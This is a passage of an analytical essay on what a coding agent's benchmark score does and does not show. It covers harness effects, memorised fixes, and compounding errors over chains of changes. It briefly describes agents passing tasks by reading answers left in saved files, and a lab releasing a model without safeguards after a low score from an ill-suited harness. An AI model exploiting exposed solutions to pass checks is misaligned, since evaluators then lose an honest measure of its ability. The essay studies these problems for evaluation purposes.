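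Cognition concedes that writing rubrics is subjective, and METR's 68% result suggests that another maintainer of the same project might apply a different standard. Like tests, a rubric can also favour one way of solving a task. Gerek and colleagues studied model-written rubrics and found that correct patches scored higher when they resembled the original repair, especially on criteria about which files to change.

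Simpler measures of quality do not use a language model, but they capture less. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark for software that runs trained models for users, compares the size and spread of an agent's changes with those of the human patch. According to the paper, such measurements do not assess maintainability or replace a maintainer's review.

Passing a rubric written by maintainers is still better evidence that maintainers would accept a change than passing tests alone, because the rubric covers some of the reasons they reject code. The rubric result is still only a prediction of their decision, so benchmark builders should check it against new decisions by maintainers who did not write the rubric.

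### What follows for Agent A

Agent A's score does not show how many of its 400 passing patches a maintainer would merge. If maintainers accepted them at the same rate as METR's reviewers accepted passing patches in that study, they would merge about 160 on first submission, or 32% of all 500. If the only obstacle were review requirements like those in SWE-Gate, and Agent A met them as often as GPT-5.5 did, they would merge about 282, or 56%. Both figures are compatible with the same 80% score, but neither is a forecast, because Agent A is a different system working on different tasks. Some of the 100 failed patches may also deserve merging, particularly on tasks with unfair tests.

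The score is more useful for comparing agents whose scores are far apart. In SWE-Gate, the four models ranked in the same order whether the researchers counted functional passes or only repairs that also met the requirement. But a modest difference in code quality could reverse Agent B's ten-task lead, even if that lead were not due to chance.

The company could estimate how many of Agent A's 400 passing patches maintainers would accept by asking them to review a random sample of 50, mixed with human patches and without labels. If they accepted 30 of the agent's 50, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%, or roughly 185 to 295 of the 400 patches. The maintainers' verdicts on the human patches would show how much of the shortfall comes from strict reviewing rather than from the agent.

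## Which system the score describes, and whether it shows ability

Agent A's 80% score measures its whole configuration, but many readers credit the model alone and conclude that it is good at software engineering. That conclusion needs evidence that the model would score about as well in a different harness. It also needs evidence that the agent worked out its repairs rather than remembering them or finding them in its workspace.

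### GPT-5.5 in two harnesses

Tran and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on MLOps-Bench in two harnesses. It completed 31.2% of the 187 evaluation tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 16.9% in a simpler harness they call a base agent. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 in the base agent raised the score by 3.5 points, so in this experiment changing the harness made about four times as much difference as changing the model.

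The 95% intervals, 25.0% to 43.1% for Codex and 8.6% to 25.9% for the base agent, overlap by less than a point. Two scores can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap slightly, because both would have to be off by a lot, in opposite directions, for the true rates to be equal. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 4.6 and 4.4 points, which gives:

standard error of the gap = √(4.6² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.4 points

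The interval for the 14.3-point gap then runs from about 2 to 27 points. This is approximate because the published intervals aren't symmetrical and both systems attempted the same tasks. Codex was probably the better harness for GPT-5.5, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

It is also unclear which feature of Codex helped. Tran and colleagues define the base agent as one that writes and executes code, but later call it "one-shot" and say it could not run tests or repair its work. If the later description is right, they compared an agent that could check its own patches with one that could not.

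A good harness adds more points to some models than to others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 16.5% of the tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 14.5% with the base agent, a difference of only 2 points.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%

On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton had tested every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent, so that the models could be compared. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran the same model in Claude Code and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's post from December 2025, gives results for four models:

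| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 came first in one harness and last in the other. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by about 9. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (here, the harness) depends on another (the model). If Claude Code had raised every score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same and either harness could have been used to rank the models.

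The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may also have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The grading was wrong too. The benchmark's builders had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was just that number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score from 78% to 95%, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard declared the benchmark solved. In total, the same model gained 36 points from the change of harness and 17 from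 the grading corrections.

Nadgir and colleagues then corrected the benchmark and ran three models in three harnesses each on the resulting 39 tasks:

| Model | Its maker's harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score in this table, so whether it is a good harness depends on the model. The models' reasoning settings also varied from cell to cell, which may explain some of the smaller differences. This is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's gap of almost 44 points, because raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest in Codex changed the result on only two tasks overall.

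Even runs with equal scores can fail different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each run failed seven tasks, and only one of those failures was shared.

A harness can change how a model works, as seen in the logs. When a paper's code broke, agents that fixed the cause succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that wrote their own version instead. Agents in Codex made direct fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also read numbers from images of charts in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent, but in only 1% in Codex. In Codex, it usually took the number from the program's output. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable".

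### What a common harness can settle

Gorinova and colleagues make this a general objection in their June 2026 position paper. They argue that a benchmark score reflects the combination of the model, the harness and the environment, which includes the repository and the software it runs on, but leaderboards list the result as the model's. In measurement theory terms, such a score lacks discriminant validity because it cannot be used to separate the quality it is meant to measure from other influences.

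Their main evidence is the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in nine harnesses with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. It scored lowest in Claude Code, the harness that had worked so well for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

Tessl, their employer, would benefit if buyers paid more attention to the software around a model. The leaderboard's figures don't depend on Tessl, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. Different organisations built the nine systems, and some may have adjusted their prompts and time limits after seeing failures on the same public tasks. The 22-point range shows how much results for one model can vary in practice, but part of it may reflect tuning to the benchmark.

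Some evaluators hold the harness constant so that they can compare models. DeepSWE runs every model in a small harness called mini-swe-agent. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also uses one harness for all models. CAIS tested its set-up by checking that it could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

This reply is partly right. If two models run in the same harness with the same budget and tests, and one does clearly better, that model is the better choice for that harness. The comparison doesn't show that it would win in other harnesses, as the reversal for Opus 4.1 shows. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison in several harnesses, including ones that suit each model, before crediting the model with a general advantage.

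Gorinova and colleagues ask for less: at least one extra run per leaderboard entry, with something other than the model changed. They accept that scores for whole systems reflect how people use agents, and object only to reporting nothing else. A company choosing between two finished products can reasonably test each model in its maker's harness, because that is what it would buy. That test compares the products, but it doesn't show which model the company should put in a harness of its own.

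### Success from memory

Even when a model does well in every harness, part of its score may come from memorization. SWE-bench Verified uses public issues and fixes, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test material.

In February 2026, OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the human repair and the tests, and it had 15 turns to elicit any knowledge of the task from the other models. Another model rated how specific their answers were. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in its questions.

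All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. When given only a task's ID, Gemini gave the corrected rule for validating usernames in Django, a Python web framework, and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the affected code word for word.

A model may recall a fix when questioned without relying on that memory when it works on the task. An ordinary attempt by GPT-5.2 at a Django task gives stronger evidence of such reliance. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and decided to include it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from the information provided.

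OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The published examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but they don't support a conclusion that strong. OpenAI said that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't report how much more likely, how many tasks each model remembered, or how many points this added.

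The possible effect on Agent A is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose it remembers the repairs for a share *c* of the tasks and passes all of those. Its success rate on the remaining tasks is then:

(0.80 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 20%, the rate on the remaining tasks is 75%, and if *c* is 50%, it is 60%. Agent A might have solved some of the remembered tasks without remembering them, so the gap between 80% and these figures does not directly measure what memory contributed.

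Whether remembered knowledge should count depends on what the score is meant to show. Knowing Django's release notes is useful to anyone who builds websites with Django, but remembering the exact fix for one old bug is of little use on a company's private code. A benchmark built from Django's history can reward both, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Solutions within reach

An agent can also pass a task without remembering or working out the answer if the benchmark's builders left the answer where the agent can find it. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro found this problem. CAIS took steps to keep agents from reaching stored solutions in its own SWE-bench Pro runs.

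In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports. At the time, there was general concern that agents might have passed some SWE-bench Pro tasks because the solutions were exposed or the public tasks were familiar. DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, which reduces the risk that agents are already familiar with them. Artificial Analysis has since changed its selection again, and version 2.1 of its coding index uses neither benchmark, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

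A benchmark can contain shortcuts that agents don't need. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 CORE-Bench tasks in which an agent could read the answer from files saved during an earlier run, without reproducing anything. After they removed or repaired those tasks and added new ones, the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, twelve configurations of Codex scored between 84% and 100%. These results make it unlikely that shortcuts explain most of the success on CORE-Bench. The agents may still have relied on memory, because the papers were public.

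### Why failure does not prove inability

GPT-5.4 failed 19 of the 39 corrected CORE-Bench tasks in the CORE-Agent harness, but completed each of those 19 in at least one of the other two harnesses. Its failures in CORE-Agent therefore don't show that it was unable to do the tasks.

One of these tasks was to measure how well a classification program performed. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. In Codex, the same model ran the program, traced a crash to an overlong file path, changed one setting and got the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the same crash in Claude Code and calculated the correct value, but reached the 45-minute limit before submitting it, so the grader recorded a failure.

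Nadgir and colleagues sorted all 56 failures in their comparison by cause. Seventeen were timeouts, but in 14 of those the agent had been trying one unsuccessful fix after another, so a longer limit might not have helped. In 18 cases the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity, and 14 of these occurred with the CORE-Agent harness. A list of failed tasks alone would not have shown which failures a different harness or a larger budget might prevent.

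Broken tasks also lower scores, and OpenAI's audits found many in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Broken tasks can go unnoticed while agents are weak. When CORE-Bench was new, the best agent scored about 20%, and few agents got far enough on the hard tasks to give a correct answer that the grader would wrongly reject.

One genuine success shows that the system can do the task at least once, but a failure shows only that this model, in this harness and with this budget, did not do it on this attempt. To argue that the model cannot do the task, evaluators have to rule out other explanations by reading the failed runs, checking the tests, allowing more time, and trying other harnesses and instructions.

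Trying many configurations and keeping the best result errs in the other direction, by overstating the success rate a user could expect. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving a task in each of three harnesses will solve it at least once 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). GPT-5.4 solved each of the 39 tasks in at least one harness, which is good evidence that it can solve them all. But a user couldn't expect a 100% success rate without knowing in advance which harness would work for each task.

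### Scores in safety decisions

The difference between a system that did not solve a task and one that cannot matters most when a laboratory treats a low score as reassurance. OpenAI says its evaluation results inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. It named coding evaluations as part of that work in both of its audits. It also warned that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

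Suppose a laboratory requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. It tests a new model in a harness that suits it as badly as CORE-Agent suited GPT-5.4, records 51%, and releases the model without the safeguards. Users then put the model in a better harness and complete 95% of the tasks. The laboratory correctly measured the system it tested, but it needed to know what the model could do in other systems that users would try.

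For a safety decision, a benchmark score that is too low is often more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can lead a laboratory to drop a precaution. A score inflated by remembered solutions may lead the laboratory to restrict a model unnecessarily or to study the wrong risk. A benchmark can contain both remembered solutions, which raise the score, and broken tests, which can lower it, so nobody can correct the score by assuming that all the errors are in the same direction.

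One coding score may not determine any of OpenAI's decisions, though the company says that results inform them. But a laboratory that cites a low score as evidence of safety should also report how hard it tried to get a higher one, including the harnesses and budgets it used and how many attempts it made.

### How to report Agent A's result

Some leaderboards already publish much of the necessary detail. Snorkel AI, for example, lists the model, harness, effort level, version and cost for each entry on a benchmark of code quality. The entries for GPT-6 Astra include two runs in Codex. In version 0.153.3 at the highest effort level, it solved 16.3% of the checkpoints by the strictest measure, at $3.87 each. In version 0.159.2 at medium effort, it solved 14.8%, at $1.33 each. If the leaderboard gave only one entry for GPT-6 Astra, readers would not see the nearly threefold difference in cost.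 They can also see from the listing that the two runs differed in Codex version as well as effort level.

Gorinova and colleagues recommend recording the model, the harness version, the exact environment and the version of the benchmark's tasks. With invented details for the parts that the example has so far left open, the company could report Agent A's result like this:

> On 1 October 2026, Model M (September 2026 release, high reasoning effort), running in Harness H version 2.4, resolved 400 (80%) of the 500 tasks in version 1.0 of the benchmark. It made one attempt at each task, with a memory limit of 16 GB and limits of 60 minutes and $5 per task. It had no access to the internet or to repository history from after the snapshot.

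The past tense is deliberate because "resolved 400 tasks" describes what happened, while "can resolve 80% of software issues" would be a claim about ability and about other code. For the remaining 100 tasks, the company should write that this configuration did not resolve them within those limits, not that Model M cannot.

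## From fixed snapshots to other repositories and to code that keeps changing

A company that reads Agent A's score may expect the agent to resolve about 80% of the issues in the company's private code, and to keep doing so as the code changes. This assumes that the score carries over to the company's own repositories and requests. It also assumes that a score measured on single changes to human-written code holds over a long series of changes in which Agent A builds on its own earlier work. The two assumptions need separate evidence, because an agent could handle unfamiliar code well and still let its own mistakes accumulate.

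### How much depends on the repository

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The main measure was how long each one waited until a person or an automated rule merged or closed it. Russo split the variation in these waits into two parts:

share between repositories = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

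Here τ² is the variance of the repositories' typical waits and σ² is the variance of waits within a repository, both on a logarithmic scale. If pull requests take 1, 2 and 4 hours to resolve in one repository and 20, 40 and 80 hours in another, most of the variation is between the two repositories.

Differences among the 392 repositories accounted for 0.39 of the variation in waiting times (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52), even after Russo adjusted for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. The equivalent statistic for results on SWE-bench Verified, the intra-repository correlation, had a median of only 0.034. The two outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but waiting times depend on reviewers and merge rules, which a benchmark leaves out.

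Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' work than people's. Among 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, a typical wait of several hours became about 2.8 times as long for an agent and 2.2 times as long for a person.

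A long wait doesn't mean the code is wrong, so these results don't show that Agent A would resolve fewer issues elsewhere. More than half of the merged agent pull requests in the wider dataset were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to judge them. Also, 285 of the 392 repositories had received pull requests from only one of the agents, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of the agent from that of the repository. But the results do show that an average over many repositories is a poor guide to what will happen in any one of them.

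### Comparing the benchmark's tasks with a company's own

Some differences between repositories can be measured in advance. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) examined the human repair for each of 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks. They measured how widely the repair spreads across the project's directories, how much of it adds code rather than removing it, and how central the affected code is. Code counts as more central if it has many import links to other files, if developers have edited it often in recent months, or if it is long and complex.

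Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures, even when both benchmarks consisted mostly of bug fixes. These differences matter because the study's six agents tended to resolve tasks whose repairs were concentrated in a few places and touched less central code.

A company can use this kind of profile to adjust a published score. Suppose 400 of the benchmark's 500 tasks need edits to one file, and Agent A resolves 352 of them (88%). It resolves 48 of the 100 tasks that need edits to several files (48%), which gives the familiar total of 400. If 70% of the company's own requests need edits to several files, a better estimate for its work is:

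0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 48% = 60%

This adjustment corrects only for the difference the company measured. It still assumes that a one-file task in the private code is as easy as a one-file task in the benchmark, which may be false if the code is in an unusual language or depends on internal tools. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend comparing benchmark tasks with a team's completed changes. They did not test whether the profile can predict success on a new request, for which no repair exists yet.

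Requests are also worded differently. People write issues for other developers, but they often give a coding agent a short, informal message in their editor. Microsoft researchers rewrote SWE-bench tasks as chat-style requests of this kind. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), a post from the Centre for Software Excellence, a research group at Huawei Canada, reports that the researchers found existing benchmarks overestimate agents' capabilities by more than 50%. If that is a relative difference, a score of 80% on the original issues would correspond to about 53% or less on the rewritten ones. Some of the drop may come from short messages leaving out information that a user still at the keyboard could supply.

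### Benchmarks built from companies' own records

A more direct approach is to build tasks from work a company's developers have already done. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) automates this at Meta. It starts with sessions in which a developer gave a coding assistant a single request and the resulting change was approved and merged. It removes that change from the current code and uses language models to discard requests that tests cannot check and tests unrelated to the change. It then runs the remaining tests three times without the change and keeps those that fail on the third run, since early runs often fail only because the test environment is still starting up.

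Harvest is a benchmark of 132 tasks filtered from tens of thousands of candidate changes. The requests are in the developers' own words and often use internal names without explaining them. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features outnumber bug fixes. Five models resolved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about a percentage point.

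Harvest resembles Meta's work much more than SWE-bench does, but it isn't a random sample of that work. It leaves out longer conversations, requests that tests cannot check, and requests that never led to a merged change. The missing requests may well be harder, because they include ones where the assistant produced nothing the developer wanted to keep.

Larger tasks leave more room for partial success. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE-Bench, which has 43 tasks from development records at Alibaba. Each task starts with a product requirement document, which describes what a new piece of software must do, including business rules and technical constraints. The reference solutions came from sessions in which users worked with a coding agent and accepted the result, and the median solution changed 1,465 lines in 15 files. Experts checked a list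 of 750 requirements for the tasks, and a language model marked each requirement as covered, partly covered or missing in an agent's patch. For the patches from one of the tested models, these marks matched the experts' on 95.2% of the requirements.

The weighted scores of the eight main models ranged from 52 to 78 out of 100. A complete delivery needed a score of at least 95 with nothing missing, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved that on 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 27%. The reference solutions averaged 98, so the standard was attainable. Unfinished features, and components that the agent had written but never connected to the rest of the program, accounted for 72% of the lost credit.

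The length of the document and the size of the change had almost no relation to the score. Unstated requirements mattered more. The models averaged 75.0 when fewer than a quarter of a task's requirements had to be inferred, and 56.8 when more than half did. A company whose developers rely on unwritten conventions should therefore expect worse results from coding agents than one whose requests spell everything out. PACE-Bench may understate this problem, because in 32 of the 43 tasks the document includes clarifications that the user had originally given later in the conversation, so the agents didn't have to ask for them.

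Supplying documentation about the private code did not reliably help at either company. On PACE-Bench, three kinds of background material changed Qwen3.7-Max's mean score on 28 tasks by −1.5 to +0.7 points. At Meta, files describing internal conventions raised the resolve rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness but did not help in one with better tools.

Model rankings may not carry over either. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by almost nine points on the merge queues of BulkPR-Bench but trailed it by seven on PACE-Bench. Each model's PACE-Bench score has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain some of the reversal.

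### Offline and online rankings of review tools

The best evidence on whether offline rankings transfer would come from ranking the same systems both offline and in live use. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI code-review tools. These tools comment on pull requests but don't write patches, so the results apply to agents like Agent A only by analogy.

The offline part has 50 pull requests in which experts had marked 136 issues that a reviewer should find. The online part covers more than 500,000 pull requests on GitHub. There, a suggestion counts as useful if the developer acted on it, and a language model decides whether that happened. Both parts use the same measures:

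precision = useful suggestions / all suggestions made

recall = issues the tool caught / all issues that counted

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eleven tools appeared in both parts. Their precision rankings offline and in use had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For F1 the correlation was −0.05, so a tool's offline F1 score was almost no help in predicting its F1 rank in use.

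Precision probably transfers because both methods penalise comments of little value. Recall differs between the methods because it depends on which issues count. Experts listed every problem they noticed, whereas developers fixed the ones that mattered to them at the time. The experts' list also missed 41 concerns, each of which at least three tools raised independently. These differences also affect F1, which combines precision with recall.

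Eleven tools are too few for firm conclusions. The interval for precision runs from 0.12 to 0.94, and the one for F1, by a standard approximation, from about −0.6 to 0.6. The online measure is also imperfect, since a developer can ignore a good suggestion. The researchers have competing interests, as most work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks.

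The offline set was more useful for following one tool over time. Zhang and colleagues had offline results from before and after five sudden shifts in a tool's online F1 score, and in all five cases the offline score moved in the same direction. So a fixed set of tasks can show that a product has improved even if it ranks different products poorly.

Russo proposes a related study for agents that write patches. It would measure how quickly an agent's pull requests get resolved in a repository during a trial period, then test whether that speed predicts later reverts, rework and abandoned work better than the agent's benchmark score does. Russo presents the idea as an untested hypothesis.

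### What resetting to a snapshot hides

Even a benchmark made from the company's own code usually resets the repository after each task, so the next task starts from code that people wrote. If the agent's patch contained a mistake that the tests missed, the reset removes it. In a real project, the mistake would stay, and code written for the next request might depend on it.

Small risks add up over a series of changes. Suppose each change leaves the code sound with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that 20 changes in a row all do so is:

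0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of such series would contain at least one unsound change. To complete 20 changes without an unsound one 90% of the time, an agent would need to leave the code sound after 99.5% of its changes.

The resolve rate doesn't measure this probability, because an agent can fail a task with an edit that leaves the code sound, and a patch that passes can introduce a fault that no test covers. Assuming independence is also a simplification. If every change were sound in half of all projects and the rate were 0.96 in the other half, the average would still be 0.98, but 72% of the series would stay sound because the failures would be concentrated in the harder projects. A fault can also make later requests more likely to fail, which worsens the damage after the first fault but doesn't change the chance of getting through all 20 requests without one.

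### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon measured what happens when the code is not reset between requests. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 Python repositories and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. Language models wrote the requests from tests the original developers had added. Models from three families then checked each request against its tests, and the developers' own code had to pass every test at every step.

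The agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the repository as its previous attempt left it. After each submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for all the requests so far. The agent gets no feedback from these tests, and it receives the next request whether or not its last attempt succeeded.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain in the same harness. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. The stricter measure in the third column also requires that every request passed when the agent submitted it and that no passing test later failed.

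| Model | Chains complete at the end | Complete with no failure on the way | Chains in which a passing test later broke | Chains completed in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
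| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 60.0% |

In their abstract, Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 95% of requests that the agents completed one at a time with the 51% of chains they completed. The first figure counts single requests and the second counts groups of 20, so the contrast does not by itself show that agents get worse when they build on their own code. If requests were independent, agents with a 95% success rate would complete only 36% of chains without a failure. Simple compounding explains the strict results well. The models failed 3% to 6% of requests at each step, which over 20 requests gives a clean chain 29% to 54% of the time, close to the range in the table.

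A controlled comparison provides evidence that mistakes damage later work. Agents received the same request twice, once on code containing an undetected mistake and once on the original developers' code at the same point. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code. The harm grew as mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was failing and on 61.1% when three or more were.

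Agents rarely noticed the problem later, and only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again. They tended to submit once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. For nine of the ten models, the most common fault was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. In a separate experiment, the models judged whether finished implementations were correct and were right only 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

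### The effect of outside feedback

Cuadron and Gupta then sent the agent a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, and the interval excluded zero for seven of the ten models. After an agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it did on sound code. Restarting without the message did not help.

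With the repairs, the share of chains in which a passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 points, and each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls. More specific feedback worked better. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the submission three times without details. Occasional false alarms did little harm, since rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered results by at most 2 points.

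In the main experiment, the messages came from the same hidden tests that decided the score, so they caught every failure that counted. A developer trying out a feature would miss some of these failures, but could describe what went wrong instead of just rejecting the work. The gain from ordinary supervision could therefore be larger or smaller than the 8-point average in the experiment.

BOBA-Bench has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. All the code is Python, and many of the repositories are small. The 20 requests come from one stretch of history, but a request doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. People have not yet reviewed the requests, and passing the tests does not show that code is readable or ready for production. Three of the Claude models, including the top scorer, could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word, although they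 did not do measurably better on the repositories they had memorised.

The harness probably doesn't explain the failures, because four of the models did not complete more chains when run in three other harnesses. But the benchmark holds much of a project's environment fixed. No colleague edits the code between requests and no outside library changes, so the chains only show how an agent copes with its own changes.

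### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

An agent's code can also cause trouble later even when it contains no detectable mistake. Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), using 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the functions the task would change and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human-written code.

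The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on its own code instead of human code. FeatBench is a benchmark of new features.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
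| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 cases. The FeatBench results are weak evidence because they compare the models on only 16 shared tasks. Each agent made only one attempt per version, so some of the differences are due to chance. But chance should favour both versions equally, and in the 454 cases where the two attempts had different outcomes, the attempt on human code succeeded 64% of the time.

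Standard measures of code quality, such as the number of branches in a function, mostly did not explain the difference. Changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. For example, the human version of a function might return an empty list when it receives no data, while the agent's version raises an error. If no existing test covers this case, both versions pass. A later feature that relies on the empty list would then crash only on the agent's code.

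BOBA-Bench found a smaller gap between agents' success when building on agent-written code and when building on human-written code. When both versions of the starting code had passed the hidden tests, the success rates differed by less than 4 points for every model, and by about 1 point on average. Its newer models may explain some of the improvement, but its repositories and tests are different too. Both studies tested how well agents, not people, can extend agents' code. Human developers may find different things confusing, so the results don't show how well a company's developers could maintain that code.

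### Why evaluators still need snapshots

Both studies of accumulated changes depend on snapshots. Cuadron and Gupta could attribute extra failures to a faulty repository only because they gave an agent the same request on two versions of the code that differed in a known way. Patel and colleagues did the same with human-written and agent-written functions. In a live project, the requests, the code and the people all change at once, so nobody can repeat a result or give a second agent the same conditions.

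Live tests are also slow. Jha and colleagues report that A/B tests at this kind of company take weeks and can give users a worse product in the meantime. A shadow run protects users, but its results vary with the state of the live systems. For a team choosing between two harness versions this week, a repeatable test on stored tasks may be the only practical option.

Snapshots become harder to run as they age. At Meta, the code-search services cover only recent versions of the code, and tools expire after 30 days to a year, so an old commit may no longer run. Public benchmarks have the same problem. When the Centre for Software Excellence ran FeatBench's own human-written solutions, only 37% passed on average, although all should have. Repairing part of the environment raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%. Before scoring any agent, the group recommends checking that the human solutions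 pass nearly every task and that an agent that does nothing passes none.

Meta addresses this by continually replacing the tasks with new ones from recent work, which also makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. But scores from March and September then come from different tasks. To find out whether Agent A's successor is better, a company has to run both agents on the September tasks while the old version is still available.

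## From agent scores to claims about developers and organisations

A company that keeps its own benchmark up to date knows how Agent A does on the company's tasks, but not whether its developers get more done with the agent, because no developer takes part in the test. The unit of analysis, which is what a study samples and measures, is the task for Agent A's 80% score. The error bar shows how much the score might change with other tasks. It gives no information about other developers or companies, and testing another 5,000 tasks would not add any.

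Field studies have a similar limit at the level of organisations. A study of eight hundred developers at one company has a large sample of developers, but it covers only one organisation.

Readers of a score often run together four claims about people and firms, and each needs a different comparison:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
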